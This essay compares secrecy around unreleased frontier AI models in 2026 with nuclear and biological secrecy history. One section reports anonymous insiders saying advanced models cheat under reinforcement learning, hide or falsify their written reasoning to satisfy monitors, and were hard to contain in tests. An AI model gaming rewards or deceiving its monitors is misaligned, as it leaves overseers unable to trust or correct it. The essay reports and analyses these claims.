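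METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 when the August Risk Report appeared, and that the model scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of the company's own tests, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic called this a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It said Model 2 had shown no new warning signs but hadn't finished the usual tests before release.

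On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model with strong mathematical abilities. Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November. She also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so such claims are easier to verify than most.

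| Capability or model | Existed by | Public learned of it | Disclosure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's result for Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 5 to 10 weeks for this result |
| Model 2 | Probably 15 July 2026, when the Risk Report's coverage ends | Mid-August 2026 | At least about a month |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Early October 2026 at the latest | Early October 2026 at the latest | Unknown |

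These gaps are mostly shorter than Kokotajlo's range, but his guess could easily be right, because the gaps are lower limits. The dates show when somebody tested or described a model, and it may have had the same abilities for months by then. The table also omits any capability that a company has never disclosed.

The public knew by October that the mathematics model existed and what it could prove, but outsiders still couldn't test how it behaved.

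If Kokotajlo's range is about right, the measured leads are weak evidence of who is really ahead. Suppose one company releases a model seven weeks before a rival releases an equally capable one, and each held its model back for three to nine months. The first company could have been anywhere from 4.4 months behind to 7.6 months ahead.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

Mills's article for Axios drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain.

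The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

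An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the statements Mills quoted, neither company denied having models much stronger than its public ones.

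More than two dozen sources is a lot for such a story, but all of them were anonymous, and Mills didn't report what share of employees agreed with them. "Far more powerful" is also vague. Anthropic's figures for Model 2 suggest a moderate improvement, although the company may have trained something better between July and November. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal use.

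### The encryption discoveries

In late 2026 two companies said they had made a dangerous discovery but did not reveal what it was. On 2 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

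The NSA sounded more worried in a separate release the same day, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The agency called the discoveries, together with future quantum computers, a "significant threat" and told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The two statements are compatible because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so an attack that takes years to become practical could still expose messages sent today.

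The agencies didn't name the companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had "separately found" the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. Both companies had reported them to the US government and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

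The two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that no one had officially identified the affected algorithms by 4 December. He understood that the people who knew had promised to keep quiet. Some of them were outside the two companies and the US government, since Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said it had been briefed. In Britain, a senior cybersecurity official urged organisations to meet their upgrade deadlines "because of the new discovery", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

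Outsiders soon began to guess which algorithms were affected. The NSA had told operators of classified systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, though it didn't call any of them broken, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The cryptography developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the companies may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, according to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. None of this confirms which algorithms are affected.

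Many people confused these findings with four papers Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers, also the work of unreleased Claude models, concern lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Their main result is a faster attack for quantum computers, but only on keys much larger than anyone uses. A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

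If the companies' account is right, the encryption findings are a case of multiple discovery. Two rivals found weaknesses that any intelligence agency would value highly, within months of each other, and neither had published anything for the other to copy. But the claim that they found them "separately" comes from the companies themselves. Without dates, outsiders can't check whether one company learned where to look from a rumour or a departing employee. Nor is it clear whether both found exactly the same weaknesses.

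Someone may have discovered the weaknesses earlier. Soghoian asked whether the NSA already knew about them and had kept them secret so that it could exploit them, a question only people with access to classified information could answer. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Withholding the methods gives defenders time to upgrade, but how much time depends on how close the next developer is to finding them.

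### What researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI that can do AI research. Twenty of them clearly addressed whether companies would release such models. Half of those expected companies to keep the models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company. "Internal" generally meant hidden from the public, but not necessarily from the government.

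| Reason the researchers discussed | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Too little computing power to serve customers as well | Internal use | 10 |
| Preventing the capability from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |

One researcher illustrated the shortage of computing power by saying that a company would have little reason to rent computing to customers if $100,000 of it did the work of researchers who cost $1 million. Another researcher expected companies to distil their best model into cheaper ones and sell only those. A start-up founder thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because investors want to see growing revenue.

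These are the views of only 25 people. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. Only seven worked at a frontier company at the time, and another four had previously. The paper's abstract also gives a higher figure of 17 out of 25 for those who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research models for internal use.

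The interviewees mostly expected companies to hold models back for commercial reasons. A year later, Mills's sources were talking about models that nobody knew how to control. A company might have both commercial and safety motives, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which one had delayed a release.

### How to measure the gap

Each developer could run a fixed set of private tests on its checkpoints during training and give the dated results to an independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish how long each capability had existed before the public learned of it, and how far the best internal model led the best public one. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported. Kokotajlo proposed a more public version, in which companies that reach a certain level on agreed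 benchmarks would post their best internal scores on a leaderboard.

The evaluator would have to use the same tests at every company. Outsiders can tell from a result of 62.8% on Anthropic's own benchmark that Model 2 is better than Mythos 5, but not whether it is better than OpenAI's internal models.

Developers could prove when they made a discovery without revealing it. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a text but can't easily turn back into the text. If a company published the hash of a dated description of its discovery, it could release the description later and show that the text hadn't changed. It would first have to add random characters to the description so that nobody could work out the text by guessing. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice research, posted a hash of one paper's title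 without adding random characters, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. Hashes from both companies could show which one found the encryption weaknesses first, though they couldn't rule out a private tip.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. Testers could download Chinese open-weight models and run private benchmarks on their own machines, which would avoid unreliable hosting companies. To test unreleased models, they would need Chinese developers to cooperate. Without that cooperation, only an intelligence agency could find out how far ahead or behind those models were.

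## What nuclear secrecy achieved

During the Second World War, the United States had to guess how far Germany's secret atomic research had progressed, and for years it overestimated. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. In debates about AI, some people treat the project as a model and others as a warning.

### The attempt to stop publication

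Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, was the first to try. In 1933 he realised that if an atom hit by one neutron released two, those two could hit two more atoms, and so on in a chain reaction. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Nobody yet knew of an element that behaved this way. In December 1938, researchers in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. If fission released enough new neutrons, Szilard's chain reaction would work.

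In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was about to publish on the same question. He suggested that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss such results privately, and said he might send a cable later. Two days afterwards Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie but didn't mention secrecy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, when weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

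At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed, although Bohr doubted that the plan would work.

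Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared losing funding for its work on nuclear power if others published first. The team had also read reports suggesting that the key facts were already public in America. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

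On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The French team's refusal had defeated a plan that nearly everyone else supported, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

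A second attempt to keep results secret succeeded a year later, as German troops overran France. In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but the head of the physics department sided with Szilard. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a uranium reactor would produce a new element usable as nuclear fuel. The element is now called plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb.

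In June, however, two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that turns into plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission, and no secrecy pact can stop people from publishing something they don't know is dangerous. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win over journal editors. The editors began sending papers on fission to his committee, which within weeks controlled all American publication on the subject without any government involvement.

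Szilard did not always favour silence. Early in 1940 he told Albert Einstein that he would publish his own paper on reactors unless the government asked him not to and agreed to act on it.

### Whether the silence slowed Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. The Americans used graphite, a form of carbon. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and concluded that it wouldn't work. Germany turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart thought the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published his figure for carbon.

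Park, Herzele and Koeth disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They used modern data to recalculate the wartime measurements in millibarns, a unit for how readily a material absorbs neutrons.

| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Best American graphite, late 1942 | 4.1 |
| Bothe's German graphite | 7.7 |

The German graphite was worse mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly even at a few parts per million. American manufacturers made purer graphite using unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. When the German army reviewed the research in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

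Fermi's secret figure would not have surprised the Germans much either, because Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist, had already predicted the 3.0 millibarns that Fermi measured. Publication would have confirmed the prediction and might have encouraged a search for better graphite, but the Germans would still have needed the coke to make it.

German secrecy made things worse. The army circulated research reports only to people who needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that a colleague had found boron in the same graphite. With that result and a better value for one other constant, Bothe could have calculated 5.0 millibarns for carbon, close to the 4.9 that the Manhattan Project used.

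Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI to see what people worried about AI might learn from them. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the first campaign was a modest success. He thinks its main effect was on institutions, as individual restraint grew into screening by journals, then civilian government secrecy, then military secrecy. Even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war.

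### What the missing papers revealed

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He concluded from this censorship that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too, according to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

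Flerov was right, but the journals' silence was not conclusive evidence. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, and American physicists might have done the same. Suppose Flerov initially thought a secret project was 20% likely, and that such a project would certainly have silenced the journals. He should then have raised his estimate to 71% if the journals had a 10% chance of falling silent without a project, but only to 33% if that chance was 50%.

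A lack of publications is a weaker clue to secret work in AI than it was in nuclear physics. Frontier AI developers already hide many of their methods for commercial reasons, so a rival learns little when one of them publishes nothing.

Flerov's letter may have made little difference, because the Soviet government had better sources. In September 1941, seven months before Flerov wrote, a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the intelligence reports with turning the Kremlin's attention to a bomb.

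### What compartmentalisation cost

Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes how the American army eventually took over the project and replaced the scientists' voluntary system with strict compartmentalisation. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most didn't know what they were making.

Restrictions on who could talk to whom had already slowed the work. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, a rare form of the element. Harold Urey, a chemist studying how to separate it, had orders not to discuss with Fermi and Szilard whether he could produce large amounts. Szilard believed that this kept American physicists from realising that a bomb was practical until their less restricted British colleagues told them. Wellerstein adds that in 1941 the chairman of the American uranium committee didn't pass on a British report explaining that a bomb was practical.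 A British visitor came to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, to speed up the programme.

Compartmentalisation also endangered the workers. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were preparing to store enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had told them how much uranium a bomb needed, but they didn't know that water slows neutrons and so makes a much smaller amount dangerous. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, noticed the problem. Army officers let the staff learn the physics only after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. An AI company could make the same mistake by hiding a model's abilities from the staff who run the model.

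### The spies and the Soviet bomb

The most damaging spies worked at Los Alamos, the compartment whose members knew the most. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, had insisted that its scientists be free to discuss the whole design of the bomb. Two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, independently gave the design to the Soviet Union.

Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, supplied key information about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Hall was 19 when he first passed on secrets in late 1944. He feared what an American monopoly might lead to. Having two sources let Soviet intelligence check each man's information against the other's.

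The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. The American lead had lasted just over four years. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months, and Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. On these estimates, espionage shortened the American lead by roughly a quarter to two-fifths.

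Any such estimate is uncertain, because the Soviet Union lacked plutonium as well as a design. Trouble with its production reactor delayed the test by 18 months, according to Weapons and Warfare. A better design couldn't have made up for that delay. The United States had also given away a good deal itself when it published an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, in August 1945. Any country could learn from it which general approaches had worked.

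Stalin was also slow to use what his spies brought him. He approved a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, but did not order an all-out effort until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. This counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's view that announcing AGI would hardly speed up a rival state that already had spies. A government may doubt a secret report, or give it low priority, until it sees the technology work in public.

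### Whether Stalin knew more than Congress

Kokotajlo claimed in his essay for the AI Futures Project that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is mostly true, although a few members of Congress knew about it.

| Date | Who learned of the project | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Soviet intelligence | Britain had decided to build a bomb |
| February 1944 | Three leaders of the House of Representatives | The project's purpose and its need for money |
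| June 1944 | Four senators | Much the same |
| April 1945 | Harry Truman, the new president | A full account |
| August 1945 | The rest of Congress and the public | That the bomb existed and worked |

The three House leaders were Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, and the senators were Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. They helped get the money through Congress without debate. Five more representatives visited Oak Ridge in May 1945. These 12 people were about 2% of the 531 members of Congress, and none of them had technical information comparable to what Fuchs and Hall supplied. In October 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (Merkulov, 1944) described efforts to learn more about uranium work abroad. Soviet intelligence had by then been following that work for three years.

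As a senator, Truman knew less about the Manhattan Project than Soviet spies did. He led an inquiry into waste in war production, but dropped his questions about the project in 1943 at the secretary of war's request. As president, he told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, and Stalin showed little surprise.

Kokotajlo also says that the project's leaders hid it partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. The chairman of the uranium committee had a similar worry in June 1940, when he dissolved its group of scientific advisers. Several of them were recent immigrants, and he worried that Congress might investigate if the government spent money on the advice of foreigners and the work then failed. Szilard said that dissolving the group halted American uranium research for six months.

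The lack of oversight let costs grow. The historian Wellerstein told Grace that Bush had expected the bomb to cost $400 million, and that it cost $2 billion.

### Who judged whether the air would catch fire

Downing's *The ultimate arms race* recounts that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some scientists wondered whether the explosion might set off a reaction that destroyed everything nearby, or even the whole world. Edward Teller had raised the possibility in 1942 at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley. He asked whether a bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen atoms, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen.

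Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion in a detailed secret report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

Nobody outside the project could check the calculation or decide how much risk was acceptable. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe said there had never been any such probability, because the reaction was impossible.

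The physicists were right, but similar experts made a serious mistake in 1954. They expected the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15. Their estimate was too low because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to face arguments with similarly high stakes but fewer calculations and more speculation. Bethe could use well-tested laws of physics to show that the fire would go out, but AI developers have no equivalent laws for calculating what goals a model will have after training.

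### The race that Germany had left

After a review in February 1942, the German army decided that its uranium research wouldn't be decisive in the war and handed it over to a civilian ministry. The Americans moved to full bomb production late that year, so they were racing hardest to beat Germany after the German army had given up on a quick result.

They found this out in November 1944, when Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, captured papers belonging to German scientists in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed two months earlier that they might use the bomb against Japan, and the project's staff now hurried to finish it before the Pacific war ended. As CERN Courier notes, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether they should continue, even though they knew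 that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat was an exception. The physicist had confided in British colleagues in 1939 because he feared a German bomb, and he left the project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they didn't hear a reason that might have made more of them reconsider.

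Szilard began asking what the bomb was for in the spring of 1945. Because of the secrecy, there was no official between the project's leaders and the president with whom he could discuss it. He wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt, who died before Szilard could deliver it. He then turned to the president of the University of Chicago, who had housed part of the project on his campus for years and only now learned that it was close to producing a bomb.

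An AI developer is less likely to misjudge its commercial rivals this badly, since it can test their public models, but it could still misjudge a foreign military project. The Manhattan Project scientists had joined to beat Germany without agreeing in advance what they would do if Germany dropped out, and by the time it did, the project was hard to stop. A developer that says it must race because of China could state beforehand what evidence would make it slow down.

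### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, which is why the Soviet Union needed four years to build a weapon whose design it largely had. A thief needs only chips to run stolen model weights, and companies buy chips for many ordinary purposes. Stolen training methods are closer to what Fuchs handed over, because the thief still has to train a model. The history may therefore give a rough idea of how much a theft of methods would help a rival, but it probably understates how serious a theft of weights would be.

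Successful nuclear projects are also easier to detect than successful AGI projects would be. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test within a month. A company could train AGI and use it for months without producing a comparable signal.

Advanced AI also has more developers than the atomic bomb did. In late 1944 the Americans had no rival within years of a bomb, so they could have paused safely. The leading AI companies are often only weeks apart. People who want a single American AGI project want to recreate the wartime position, but they would have to merge existing companies and would still face competition from Chinese developers.

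Tooze rejected the comparison because businessmen are now in charge. Private ownership makes some secrets harder to keep, since a company that overspent its budget fivefold would have to explain itself to investors. But it gives the people judging a model's safety a financial reason to release it or keep using it, which Bethe didn't have when he checked Teller's idea.

Kokotajlo's argument from this history depends less on these differences, because he is mostly concerned with who knows about a project and who can object to it. Bush made a similar argument in a September 1945 letter to Truman, which Wellerstein quotes. He warned that the United States couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists, and that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world". He wanted to share scientific knowledge, but not the details of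 how to build a bomb, in return for international control of atomic weapons. Kokotajlo proposes almost the same division for AI. He would tell the public what a model can do but keep its weights secure.

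## What secrecy and accidents in biology show

After Hiroshima, Bush hoped that governments would bring atomic weapons under international control. Governments later went further with biological weapons. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling them. But the convention provided no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was greatly expanding a secret biological weapons programme at about the time it signed.

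### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in the 1920s with germs found in nature. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Soviet leaders decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a second programme, which would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. President Nixon had just ended the American programme. Soviet biologists encouraged the decision because their field had fallen behind and military work was a way to bring in the new techniques.

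Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, provided cover for much of the work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and two civilian ministries, plus five military sites. The West didn't learn the programme's full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, at least 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban.

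Western governments had suspected something earlier, but they had little evidence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' description of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that American intelligence on the subject was meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. Even the defectors couldn't explain everything, because Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top. Historians still don't know whom the weapons were meant for.

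Neither side could check what the other was doing, and the United States made this worse. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign falsely implying that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped, and so further encouraged the Soviet programme. American openness had a drawback too. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a design in documents that the United States had declassified.

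The suspicion outlasted the Soviet Union. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Convention. According to *Nuclear blindness*, the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about it in 1993, and Western experts had been unable to visit the military sites. After Vladimir Putin came to power, officials went back to denying the violation. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* points out that without verification nobody could independently confirm that countries had dismantled their old programmes. The United States questions whether Russia and China have fully ended theirs, while Russia accuses the United States of doing banned research in other countries.

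Inspections might not have shown whether a country had a biological weapons programme, because much of the equipment and material also has peaceful uses. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* recounts that the United States withdrew its support for a draft verification agreement in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would give the false impression that they could detect a weapons programme.

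### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

Soviet weapons research had endangered civilians before the Second World War. In 1937 a scientist unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two people. All three died, and the government moved his institute to an island. But in 1979 the military microbiology facility Compound 19 was in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people.

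On 2 April that year, anthrax spores escaped from the compound and the wind carried them south. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the escape to workers who removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The true toll may have been higher, since the KGB confiscated the hospital records and witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths.

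Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was believable because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock, and animals south of the city had died of it. Soviet physicians presented this explanation in the United States in 1988, and four of the scientists who later disproved it then thought it plausible but in need of more evidence. That year, the newsletter that carried Meselson's article *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

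Independent investigators finally reached the city in June 1992. They gathered evidence from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the government had drawn up to pay compensation. Then they mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. They placed 57 in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the edge of the city, and three of the other nine lived in that strip. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

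Five of the dead lived and worked elsewhere, but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip from 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April and rarely did so again that month. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores caused the whole outbreak.

Doctors didn't confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the dates Meselson and colleagues collected. At least 27 people who died later had not yet fallen ill. A warning on 2 April would have given doctors time to treat many of them with antibiotics before they had symptoms. But nobody has established when the compound's staff realised what had happened, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to concealment.

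The meat explanation also affected the response. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and police at checkpoints burned uninspected meat. But 18 of the recorded patients worked at one ceramics factory, so their workmates may have needed the antibiotics more than their families did. A vaccination campaign that began in mid-April reached more people at risk, though it left out anyone over 55.

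Doctors in other countries also went without information they could have used. They had very limited data on inhaled anthrax, and estimated that people fell ill two to six days after breathing in the spores. In Sverdlovsk, people most often fell ill after nine or ten days, and one person who died fell ill after 43. The corrected figures appeared only 15 years after the outbreak. Until then, a doctor who relied on the old estimate might have stopped giving antibiotics weeks too early.

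### The dispute over two bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government on research that people could misuse, voted unanimously against publishing the papers in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments, but it had no legal power over them, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

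The board argued that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits of publication. Supporters of publication said the results could help scientists watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds and prepare vaccines or treatments.

The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the natural virus was. By January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections, or 59%. In *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese objects that this figure counts only severe cases. If doctors had missed nine mild infections for every confirmed one, the death rate would have been about 6%. Other scientists defended estimates of 30% to 80%.

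It was too late to keep secret that such a virus was possible. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The board could still try to keep the method secret. Meanwhile, 40 flu researchers started a voluntary pause that lasted a year, as *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts.

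In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers, decided the work was less dangerous than it had seemed, and reversed its recommendation. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, also gave a practical reason, which was that there was no good international system for sending the withheld details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. *Nature* published its paper in May.

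### Sixty people and a secret

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although their parents could have avoided passing on the virus by a safer method. Many scientists condemned the experiment as unnecessary and premature, particularly because the girls could pass the changes on to their own children. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

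*The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) reports that, by his publicist's count, about 60 people outside the study knew or suspected what the biophysicist was doing before the news broke.

| Person | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford | The plan early on, and later the pregnancy | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval |
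| Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company | The pregnancy | Objected, and asked not to be kept informed |
| Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician | That He planned the study and claimed to have ethical approval | Criticised him at length and assumed he had dissuaded him |
| Steve Lombardi, a business consultant | He's ambition to edit embryos | Told him to deal with the ethics, and approached investors |
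| Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist | Attended a meeting with prospective parents, but denies knowing about plans to implant edited embryos | Nothing, because he considered it none of his business |

If each of the 60 had an independent 5% chance of going public, the chance that all would stay silent would have been only about 5% (0.95^60). But their decisions weren't independent, because many had the same reasons for keeping quiet. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) notes that some said they had been uncertain about the biophysicist's intentions. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds that scientists expect private correspondence to stay private, that a scientist who broke this trust could lose collaborators, and that people outside China had no obvious authority to tell. Not all 60 could have stopped the experiment. Jennifer Doudna, a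 pioneer of the editing method, for example, heard about the births only days before the public did.

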